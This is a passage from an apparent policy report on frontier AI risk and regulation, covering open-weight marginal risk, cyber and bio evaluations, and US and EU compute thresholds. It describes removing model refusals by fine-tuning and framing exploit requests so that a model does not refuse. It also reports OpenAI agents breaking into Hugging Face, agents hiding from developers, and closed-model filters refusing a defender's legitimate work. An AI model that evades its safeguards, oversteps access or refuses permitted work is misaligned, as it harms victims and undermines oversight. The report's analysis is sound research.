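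The size of a possible harm can't justify a law by itself, because a large enough imagined harm would justify almost any law, including a very expensive or useless one. Supporters also have to show how a particular rule would reduce the risk, and they should compare it with other uses of the money. Spending $50 million on hospital security, for example, might do more good than spending it on AI audits.

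The evidence so far makes a 0.5 percent yearly risk of a $100 billion harm hard to dismiss, at least for cyberattacks. A risk of that size gives reasonable support to a cheap law that would prevent some accidents or misuse, but much weaker support to one that costs billions or bans a whole class of models.

### Evidence that would change minds

A larger trial with current models would be the most useful new evidence on biological risk. A rough calculation suggests that, if success were as rare as it was in 2025, researchers would need well over 400 people in each group to have a 90 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial should include some trained biologists and have participants combine the steps. If AI made success several times as likely, sceptics would have to take biological risk much more seriously. A clear finding of little or no effect would weaken the case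 for special duties on biological risk, at least until models improved again.

For cyberattacks, AISI is building simulated networks with active defenders and systems that respond to intruders. If AI models regularly succeeded there without human help, that would answer the main objection to AISI's present results. If several generations of models kept failing, that would suggest that ordinary security is keeping up. Real attacks would be better evidence, particularly if investigators could show that the attackers would have failed without AI. Developers of closed models can limit who uses these capabilities, but open models gain them some months later.

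Evidence on loss of control will be harder to interpret. Sceptics would need to reconsider if agents with normal safeguards in place attacked outsiders or hid from their developer for weeks. Supporters should become less worried if companies fixed their test environments, let outsiders search for hidden activity, and found that serious incidents stopped even as agents became more capable. Cotra's six-month period ends around the end of February 2027. If no hidden agents have been found by then, that will be informative only if someone independent has looked for them.

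## How much danger the release of weights adds

The marginal risk of releasing a model's weights is the danger that the release adds beyond what people can already do. This risk may be small even for a model that could help somebody cause a catastrophe, if attackers can already get the same help from a search engine, from another open model or by tricking a closed one. People who disagree about open weights are often comparing the new model with different alternatives.

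### Six steps for one threat

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a six-step method for estimating marginal risk, adapted from the way security engineers analyse threats. Several of them worked for organisations that release or host open models, including Meta, EleutherAI and Hugging Face. One threat they worked through was the use of AI to find flaws in software. In early 2024 their answers were roughly these:

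1. Name the threat and the attacker. A lone hacker, a small group or a state uses a model to search software for flaws it can exploit.
2. Describe the risk without open models. Attackers have long had automated tools, such as programs that feed software strange inputs until it breaks. An attacker needs only one good flaw, while a defender has to worry about all of them.
3. Describe the existing defences. Companies layer their protections, search their own software with the same tools, and pay outsiders who report bugs.
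4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk despite those defences. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no attacker who had successfully automated this work with an open model.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt. They can use models too, and they have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
6. State the assumptions. Defenders must keep that advantage and pay to use it, and better models must not sharply change the balance between attack and defence.

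Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low. But they found considerable marginal risk for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models had already done a lot of harm and good defences were hard to find. They also examined seven earlier studies of misuse and judged six incomplete. Those six weren't necessarily wrong, but none could show on its own that open weights had made society less safe.

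The result of the fourth step depends heavily on what the open model is compared with. A new open model may look dangerous compared with a web search but harmless compared with a closed model that anyone can trick. Kapoor and colleagues warned against assuming that closed models are safe. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, but criminals looking for software flaws make much the same requests as a company's own security team.

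The method isn't enough on its own to decide whether to release a model, because it doesn't account for the benefits. It also misses threats nobody has thought of, and Kapoor and colleagues deliberately left out the risk of AI systems seizing power on their own.

### What has changed since 2024

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, reported to the president that there was too little evidence to justify restricting open weights. It recommended that the government monitor the risks, and it didn't rule out restrictions later. This was a fair reading of the evidence available at the time.

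The answer to the fourth step has since changed for software flaws. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, includes an October 2026 experiment with GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Firefox's developers publish their security fixes before the finished update reaches users. GLM-5.3 used such fixes to build working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. This was a demonstration by researchers, so it shows what an attacker could do but not how often attackers do it. It is still much stronger evidence than the NTIA had.

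When the NTIA reported, Meta's Llama models were among the strongest open models, and an American rule would have applied to Meta. In 2026, the strongest open models are mostly Chinese.

### How far open models trail

The lag between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare for each new danger, but it is months rather than years. In July 2026 UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at 4 to 7 months for hacking skills, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

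UK AISI gave models 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a technically minded novice could do to ones that need ten years' experience, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. UK AISI also ran the models on simulated company networks, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. UK AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. It probably underestimated the open models slightly in both tests, since it made no special effort to improve their performance.

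Other evaluators have reached somewhat different figures. Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index of general ability, found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed by an average of four months since January. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months before.

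| Evaluator and date | Ability measured | Open model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | Average of the leading models | 4 |
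| CAISI, April 2026 | General ability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability | GLM-5.2 | 6 |

The choice of test explains part of the disagreement. A developer can prepare a model for a public test, deliberately or by accident, but not easily for one that only the evaluator has seen. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test. The table therefore gives a rough range of four to eight months, and the differences within that range are too small to show a trend. Epoch AI's October figure doesn't show that the gap in hacking has started to widen again, because its index and UK AISI's tasks measure different things.

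### Kimi K3 and the hardest attacks

A lag in months can also hide a large difference in what models can do. In July, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 after it went on sale and shortly before its weights were due to be released. They published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) within a week of the launch.

On The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, which Claude Mythos Preview had first done only about three months earlier. But Kimi K3's average was close to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was five months old, so the three-month gap understates how far behind it was.

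The two institutes also used ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser and scores how far it gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to The Decoder. The most serious result in the test is the ability to run any command on the target. The best closed models achieved this for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 for none.

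The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain the gap. If Chinese developers train their models partly on the answers of American models, they would find few advanced attacks to copy, because American models usually refuse to produce them. This explanation is still a guess. A few months later, GLM-5.3 was building working attacks on Firefox. The two tests differ too much to compare directly, but it would be unwise to assume that the gap in July will last.

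TechInformed reports that Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence. A licence can limit how honest companies use a model, but it won't stop an attacker who already has a copy.

### What the lag implies

When a closed model first shows a dangerous ability, an open model with much the same ability is likely to follow some months later, and its developer cannot monitor its use or withdraw it. UK AISI calls this interval "preparation time". Defenders with early access to the best closed models can use those months to find and fix flaws before everyone else has an equally good tool.

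OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to its first customers in September 2026, after classing its hacking skills as "Critical". If open models stayed four to eight months behind, one with similar skills would appear between January and May 2027. This is an extrapolation from a few models, and UK AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will match the jump in ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Open models could take longer to match Astra, or a developer could keep its strongest model closed.

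The later model may also be cheaper to use. A full run of the network attack cost UK AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, at list prices, and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 or $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker can afford many more failures at $1.19 each.

Attackers can remove an open model's refusals, but often they wouldn't need to. Kimi K3 attempted every kind of attack that UK AISI and CAISI asked for, even with its safeguards in place. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most hacking requests with an openly malicious purpose, but never refused to help build an exploit when the request was framed as a technical task. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models. The biology test scored whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answer was right, so it doesn't show that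 GLM-5.2 would help anyone make a weapon.

### OpenAI's attempt to find the worst case

Before releasing an open model, a developer can try to turn it into the version a skilled attacker would want. OpenAI did this in 2025 with gpt-oss, its first open language model in several years. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could not build such a model from scratch but could train it much further.

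The OpenAI team first cut the model's refusals to nearly zero without much loss of ability. They then trained one version to be as good as possible at biology, with access to a web browser, and another at hacking. They compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

The biology version scored below o3 on every internal test but one, where it was a single point ahead. On outside tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser. It did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The extra training in hacking achieved very little. Without hints from the researchers, the model failed every simulated network attack, mostly because it managed its time badly and gave up on promising ideas.

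According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach "High" capability in either field. A model with "High" capability in biology would give a novice real help in making a known biological threat. OpenAI released gpt-oss, which the study said might add a little to the biological risk from open models.

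This was a much better test than asking the released model dangerous questions and counting its refusals. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and two of its choices affect the estimate of marginal risk in opposite directions. It didn't give the rival open models the same harmful training, so it probably underestimated what attackers could already do with them. In biology, it compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that had no refusals, reasoning that an attacker might get around o3's safeguards. If those safeguards worked reasonably well, attackers could get less help from o3 than the comparison assumed, and gpt-oss added more risk than the comparison showed.

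The tests were also mostly harmless stand-ins for the steps of an attack, and the team had only modest amounts of specialised training data. The finding is now out of date for open models in general, because Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scores about 152 on Epoch AI's index, while gpt-oss-120b, the larger version, scores about 141. Wallace and colleagues expected this and wrote that even small open models might eventually reach the High level if progress continued.

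They also identified a weakness in the idea of marginal risk. A developer may truthfully say that its model is only slightly more dangerous than the best open model, and the next developer may then say the same. Suppose each release raises an attacker's chance of success by 5 percent relative to the last. After ten releases the chance is about 63 percent higher, though no single release raised it much. They therefore recommended looking at absolute risk as well.

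The right comparison also depends on who is deciding. A developer can reasonably ask what its own model would add. A government able to stop every release should consider the combined effect of all of them, but one that could stop only American companies should leave out any danger that Chinese releases would create anyway. An American ban might then prevent very little misuse while taking a good deal away from American users.

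### Leaving the knowledge out

Safeguards would be harder to remove if the model had never learned the dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The researchers, from EleutherAI, UK AISI and Oxford, listed terms common in papers on dangerous biology. Their strictest filter dropped every document containing at least two of the terms, about 8 to 9 percent of the total. A milder version used a small model to check the flagged documents in the last stage of training and restore the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training.

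On questions related to biological weapons, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing when they had to judge each answer separately. They did as well as an unfiltered model on subjects outside biology. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing knowledge with 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of relevant text. The filtering held up far better than safeguards added after training, which usually fail within a few hundred steps.

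The method's clear weakness is that a filtered model could still use dangerous information if somebody put it in the prompt or let the model search for it. Another technique, which disrupts the model's processing of dangerous subjects, helped, but every defence failed when the researchers both trained the model further and supplied the information. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if the information is easy to find, the attacker could simply read it, so the model adds little. That is right for a single fact, but a stronger model might still help by explaining a difficult paper or combining several.

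The tests were multiple-choice questions about related but harmless biology, so they measured knowledge rather than the ability to help with laboratory work. The result also may not hold for models hundreds of times larger, which may infer some of what the filter removed.

OpenAI's experience suggests that mild filtering isn't enough. OpenAI removed hazardous biological text from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the share of several biology datasets. Yet compared with a closed model that had not had the same reduction, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as expected from its general ability. Removing far more might work better, but would presumably make the model less useful to biologists. Filtering also looks less promising for hacking, which draws on the same knowledge as ordinary programming.

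### When the closed models refused

Open weights can also reduce risk by helping defenders. The best example comes from the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Sherman (2026) describes the incident in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*.

Hugging Face needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions to find out what the intruder had done. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it first tried leading closed models over the internet. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a victim from an attacker. The company then switched to GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what would normally have taken days, without having to send stolen passwords or other sensitive data outside its systems. Fortune (2026) reported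 that this part of the story attracted even more attention than the attack.

Hugging Face's business depends on open models, but its conclusion was modest. It advised companies to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident, and said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on closed models. A closed developer could reduce the problem by approving trusted defenders in advance, but this would be less useful to a small company that hadn't thought to apply, and the data would still leave the defender's machines.

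GLM-5.2 was good enough to read the logs despite being months behind the best closed models, so the episode doesn't show that defenders need the newest weights to be public immediately. Hugging Face would still have had GLM-5.2 that week if the release of unusually dangerous models had been delayed. Defenders may need something better, though, as attacks become more sophisticated.

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, saw "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue", SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. He said Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had refused to work on. He has a good point about tasks an open model already does well, since refusing those mostly inconveniences honest users. But the point doesn't apply to the most serious attacks in ExploitBench, which the best closed models could often complete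 and Kimi K3 could not.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system which stops one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos, who opposes opening up dangerous capabilities, calls this overstated. He says a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can.

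The two sides are partly describing different defenders. A browser company can fix a flaw once and send the update to everyone, which supports Delangue. But publishing the fix also reveals to attackers where the flaw is, and the Firefox experiment shows that an AI model can now exploit it before users have the update. The company can shorten the delay between publishing a fix and updating its users, but a hospital with old equipment that nobody dares to restart may stay exposed for months. So open models may well help the best defenders while leaving the weakest ones worse off.

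### Why biology may be different

The argument that openness helps defenders is much weaker for biological weapons. Software companies can distribute a fix almost instantly, and a harmful program usually stops being useful once everyone has installed the fix. A new pathogen spreads by itself, and defenses against it take far longer to develop and distribute. Even the first Covid-19 vaccines, which were developed extraordinarily fast, took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to approval. Factories then had to make billions of doses.

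An open model might help a vaccine researcher just as it helps an attacker. But better advice can't do much to shorten clinical trials or build factories, so the defender gains less from it. A warning of four to eight months, which is long enough to fix a great deal of software, is also too short to prepare a country for an unfamiliar disease.

People attempting a biological attack could also easily be infected or caught. Kapoor and colleagues pointed to two early studies in which language models gave people little more access to dangerous information than the internet did, and thought lack of information might not be the main barrier to an attack. Governments can also strengthen defences that work against many diseases, such as better ventilation and stocks of protective masks.

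Current models know more than those early ones. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models now beat its baseline of PhD-level experts by up to 60 percent on some specialised questions in chemistry and biology. But AI made little measurable difference to the beginners in the 2025 laboratory trial, who used closed models without the usual safety filters. An open model of the same ability would have given an attacker much the same help, so the result is some evidence that open models of that generation added little danger, at least when beginners used them.

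The worst case is therefore more worrying in biology than in hacking, but the evidence that models help attackers is weaker. A cautious person could still reasonably want stricter limits on open weights for biology. Filtering the training data is an attractive way to set them, because it targets biology without stopping a developer from releasing the model.

### Measuring the difference

To show how much danger the release of weights adds, a trial that compares people using AI with people using the internet would need a third group. The first group would use only the internet, the second would also use the best closed model with its normal safeguards, and the third would use the best open model with its refusals removed. The difference between the second and third groups' results would measure the danger added by open weights. If the two groups did equally well, restricting open models would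 bring little benefit until closed models became harder to misuse. If only the third group succeeded, the case for restricting weights would be much stronger.

For hacking, records of real attacks would be more useful than another test. Investigators would need to establish which model the attacker had used and whether the developer of a closed model would have stopped the attack. This won't always be possible, as Hugging Face could not tell at first whether its attacker was using an open or closed model. Governments could more easily measure how long hospitals, utilities and small businesses take to install urgent security fixes. If most took a month, a six-month lag would be valuable, but if many took a year, open models would regularly be released before the fixes were installed.

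Evaluators independent of the developer should run a worst-case test like OpenAI's on new open models. They should run the same test on older open models, and compare the results with a fixed baseline, such as the models available in 2024, as well as with the latest rival. The fixed baseline would reveal small increases in danger that add up over several releases but go unnoticed in each one. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 was not a worst-case test because it left the model's refusals in place, and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 covered only hacking.

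The results also need to come out before the weights do. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release in 2025, but the results stayed inside the government for months. The Kimi K3 assessment came out four days before Moonshot's planned deadline for releasing the weights. That is too short for a laboratory trial, so evaluators would have to run such trials on the closed models, months before an open model caught up.

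## Which developers the laws reach

No one has to test a model before releasing it unless a law covers its developer. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have such laws, and Congress has a bill, the FRONTIER Act. All five start with the amount of computation used in training. The American texts then sort developers by revenue or spending, while the EU sorts models by risk. The American texts cover hardly any startups. The EU's rules cover many more but require little of most of them.

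### The five texts side by side

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), calls the three state laws "substantially harmonized" and thinks they already amount to a national standard, because frontier developers offer their models in all three states.

The table's American rows come from the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* as amended, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), and the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) as introduced.

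| Text | Developers covered | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP; "large" above $500 million in annual revenue | All: short report at release, incident reports within 15 days. Large: published safety framework, risk assessments, quarterly summaries of risk from internal use | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
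| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same | As California, but incident reports within 72 hours. Large: also a filing with the state and a share of its costs | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation, large developers only |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027; framework and audit from 2028) | Same | As New York. Large: also a yearly outside audit | Same as New York |
| EU AI Act (in force) | Providers of general-purpose models, usually above 10^23 FLOP; stricter rules for "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 | All: technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data. Systemic risk: testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
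| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Anyone above 10^26 FLOP, with two higher tiers set by revenue and AI spending | All: report at release, incident reports within 72 hours. Large: framework, registration, yearly audit. Very large: continuing outside assessment | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million per day for breaking an emergency order |

A developer that crosses 10^26 FLOP but earns less than $500 million a year has few duties under California's SB 53. When it releases a model, it must publish its web address, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions. Most companies would put this information on a product page anyway. The developer must also report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the state can fine only large developers, so a smaller one that ignored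 these duties would face no civil penalty under the law. New York and Illinois have the same gap. The FRONTIER Act would close it by fining frontier developers of any size that break its rules.

Even large developers face only small fines under the state laws. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of the $500 million in revenue at which a developer counts as large. The EU, by contrast, could fine a company with $20 billion in worldwide turnover up to $600 million. Under the FRONTIER Act, each day counts as a separate violation, so a breach that lasted a year could cost $365 million.

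The texts also differ on which incidents a developer must report. The state laws require a developer to report the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI could plausibly have argued that it didn't have to report it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have to report a loss of control even if it caused no death or injury.

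Developers have 72 hours to report an incident in Illinois and New York and 15 days in California, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). OpenAI found the evidence against its own agents on 20 July. A report on an incident discovered that day would be due on 23 July in Illinois and New York and on 4 August in California.

### The federal tiers

The FRONTIER Act's top tier, "very large frontier developer", covers a developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development during the preceding 36 months. Because revenue is totaled over three years, an average of about $1.7 billion a year is enough to meet the revenue threshold. The "large" tier requires revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over the same period.

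The federal bill's thresholds differ from the states'. A startup that had spent $2 billion on AI while earning $60 million over three years would be large under the federal bill but not under any state law. A software company with $800 million in annual revenue that had spent $300 million on AI, including one frontier model, would be large under the state laws but not under the bill.

The federal definition of an affiliate appears to contain a drafting error. California adds in the revenue of any company that controls the developer "directly or indirectly", but the federal definition mentions only control through an intermediary. Read literally, it leaves out a direct parent company. A rich company could then keep its AI laboratory in a lower tier by owning it directly, which can't be what the sponsors intended.

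A very large developer would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether the developer's safeguards were good enough for the expected benefits of its models to outweigh their catastrophic risk. The organization would report at least every six months and would also cover models that the developer used only internally.

The emergency power has no revenue test, so it could reach a startup that had trained one enormous model and earned nothing, even though that startup would have few routine duties. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict any frontier developer's work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and renewing a final order would require a new finding. The developer could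 demand a quick hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that sponsors introduced the bill on 23 July and the House sent it to two committees the same day. It lists no later action by early September.

### Counting the computation

Developers can estimate training computation with the formula C = 6ND. C is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens it processes in training. For each token, predicting the next one takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, which gives the 6 in the formula.

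Mistral Large 4, a model from the French company Mistral, uses 49 billion parameters per token. Many recent models contain far more parameters than they use at once, but only the active ones count toward training compute. Training takes about six operations per active parameter, or about 294 billion per token. At that rate, a model would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP after about 34 trillion tokens and California's threshold of 10^26 after about 340 trillion.

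Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens in 2024. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold and well below the American one. A model of Mistral's size would reach the European threshold at 34 trillion tokens, about twice as much text as Meta used, and the American one at 340 trillion, more than twenty times as much. It could therefore come under the EU's stricter rules long before any American frontier law applied to it.

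Converting each compute threshold into a rough dollar cost shows which developers can afford to cross it. The conversion assumes a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. These are round figures for illustration, and the totals leave out staff, data and failed experiments.

| Threshold | Chip-hours | Rent at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP (American texts) | 69 million | $140 million |
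| 10^25 FLOP (EU, systemic risk) | 6.9 million | $14 million |
| 10^23 FLOP (EU, general-purpose model) | 69,000 | $140,000 |

Almost any funded startup could afford the smallest of these runs. A model with 7 billion parameters, which would run on a good laptop, reaches 10^23 FLOP after training on about 2.4 trillion tokens.

### Where the count misleads

Distillation is the most obvious problem. A small "student" model trained on the answers of a large "teacher" may pick up skills that would have taken far more computation to learn from ordinary text. Training a student with 20 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about 1 percent of the American threshold, however much computation went into the teacher. The state laws count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards a model's total, but don't mention the computation that another model used to write its training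 examples.

New York's legislature originally tried to deal with this. The first RAISE Act also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million, according to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*. The amended text has no such clause. The clause would have closed part of the gap, but it would also have covered some startups, since a startup can easily afford $5 million. It would still not have covered the student model in the example, which would cost about $1.7 million at the prices above.

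Fine-tuning adds even less to the total. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models by retraining them on about 300 million tokens of biology text. Doing the same to a model with 49 billion active parameters would take roughly 9 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a millionth of California's threshold. Removing a model's refusals usually takes less compute than that. A model can therefore become considerably more dangerous with almost no change in the compute total that the laws rely on.

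The thresholds also leave out the computation a model uses when someone runs it. A model can often solve a harder problem if it reasons for longer or tries many times. If a model succeeds in 5 percent of attempts at some attack, twenty independent attempts give it about a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A user who gives a small model more time or more attempts may get further than someone who briefly uses a model ten times its size. Training thresholds also don't reflect how many copies of a model a company runs at once, and hundreds of agents worked together in the attack on Hugging Face.

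These problems all make the thresholds too narrow, but thresholds can also be too broad, since a company may use 10^26 FLOP to train a mediocre model. Developers also keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation, so a fixed threshold corresponds to a more capable model each year.

Legislators still have good reasons to use training computation as the threshold. SB 53 instructs California's Department of Technology, when it reviews the definitions, to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Training computation meets the first two criteria well and the third adequately. A test of dangerous capabilities would measure the right thing, but nobody can run one before the model is trained.

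The EU's AI Act partly solves the problem of a fixed compute threshold by treating 10^25 FLOP as only a presumption of systemic risk. A developer can argue that its model doesn't pose such a risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold, for instance because of its capabilities or number of users. The American texts have no equivalent, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP is outside them entirely, even if it is dangerous. The European approach fits the danger better but gives officials more discretion, which worries both startup advocates and free-speech critics.

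### Regulating the company instead

Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that laws should select developers mainly by characteristics of the company. For instance, a law could apply to a company based on its spending on AI research and development, rather than the computation used for a particular model.

Their argument is partly about the weaknesses of compute thresholds. A company that spends billions on AI can't escape a spending threshold by distilling its best model or by shifting computation from training to use. They also think much of the risk comes from how a company behaves. A laboratory may guard its weights badly, or let its agents work on internal systems without supervision, whichever model is involved. The July break-in supports this second point, because a report on a single model might easily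 have left out OpenAI's poor containment and slow detection.

Lawmakers have already adopted part of the idea. New York first defined large developers by computation. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment replaced this with California's test of $500 million in annual revenue. The FRONTIER Act goes further by counting AI spending. All the American texts still combine computational and financial tests, because a company's finances matter only if it has trained a model using more than 10^26 FLOP.

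Revenue is a worse test than spending for deciding which developers the laws should cover. A laboratory funded by investors, with no revenue, could spend $5 billion on frontier models without counting as large under any state's law. It would also stay in the lowest federal tier, because the bill's higher tiers require revenue as well as spending. If it never released a model, it wouldn't even have to publish the short report. This is an odd result for laws about catastrophic risk, since such a laboratory might be very capable and face no pressure from customers. A test based on spending alone would cover it.

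Small developers are a harder problem for a company test. Governor Newsom's objection that a small model might be as dangerous as a large one also applies to small companies, and a spending threshold would by design exempt a dangerous model that was cheap to build. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach therefore makes sense only as long as the worst dangers appear first at the companies that spend the most. The evidence on hacking supports that assumption for now, but those companies are ahead by only several months.

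### The EU's open-source exemption

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain who counts as a provider. The Commission's *Learn more about guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* defines a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The rules apply to any developer that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

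Developers of open models get a limited exemption. They don't have to supply technical documentation to companies that build on the model or, on request, to the authorities, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. They must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. This is sensible enough, since outsiders can study an open model, but the published weights don't reveal what text it was trained on.

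To qualify for the exemption, a developer must release its model under a licence that lets people use, modify and redistribute it freely. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that making money from access ends the exemption. A developer that offers its model free to hobbyists but charges businesses for a licence would lose it. So would one that collects users' personal data in return for access, unless it did so strictly for security. These conditions matter because several developers publish their weights under custom licences, which people call "open" without checking the terms.

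The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. A developer that publishes the weights of such a model must assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect its systems, just as a closed developer must. The exemption therefore mainly helps developers of small and medium-sized models, and does not help open developers at the frontier, whose models are the ones in dispute.

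### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

Under EU rules, someone who modifies a general-purpose model can become the provider of a new one. The usual test is whether the modification took more than a third as much computation as the original. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers will become providers only in exceptional circumstances. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes the test a little more cautiously, as a presumption within a case-by-case judgement of whether the model has changed significantly. On that reading, a much smaller modification might count if it greatly increased the model's risk.

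A fine-tuner often can't find out how much computation the original developer used. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* says the guidelines supply substitute figures for such cases. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, these are a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other model.

The rule gives much more protection to people who adapt large models than to people who adapt small ones. At the prices above, a company that starts from a model trained with 10^26 FLOP could spend over $40 million on further training before it reached a third of the original compute. A company that starts from a model just over the 10^23 line would reach that point for less than $50,000, but its duties would be modest because they cover only its own changes, such as the data it added. Anyone who becomes the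 provider of a modified systemic-risk model takes on the full duties for it, including notifying the Commission.

American law handles fine-tuning less explicitly. SB 53 counts the original training run and later fine-tuning together toward its computation threshold, but it defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computation. A company that adds 10^20 FLOP to someone else's 10^26 therefore does not qualify. New York's definition is nearly identical. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act use looser wording, so a court might have to decide whose computation counts, though it would be unlikely to decide that brief fine-tuning made someone a frontier developer.

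### What startups and open laboratories owe

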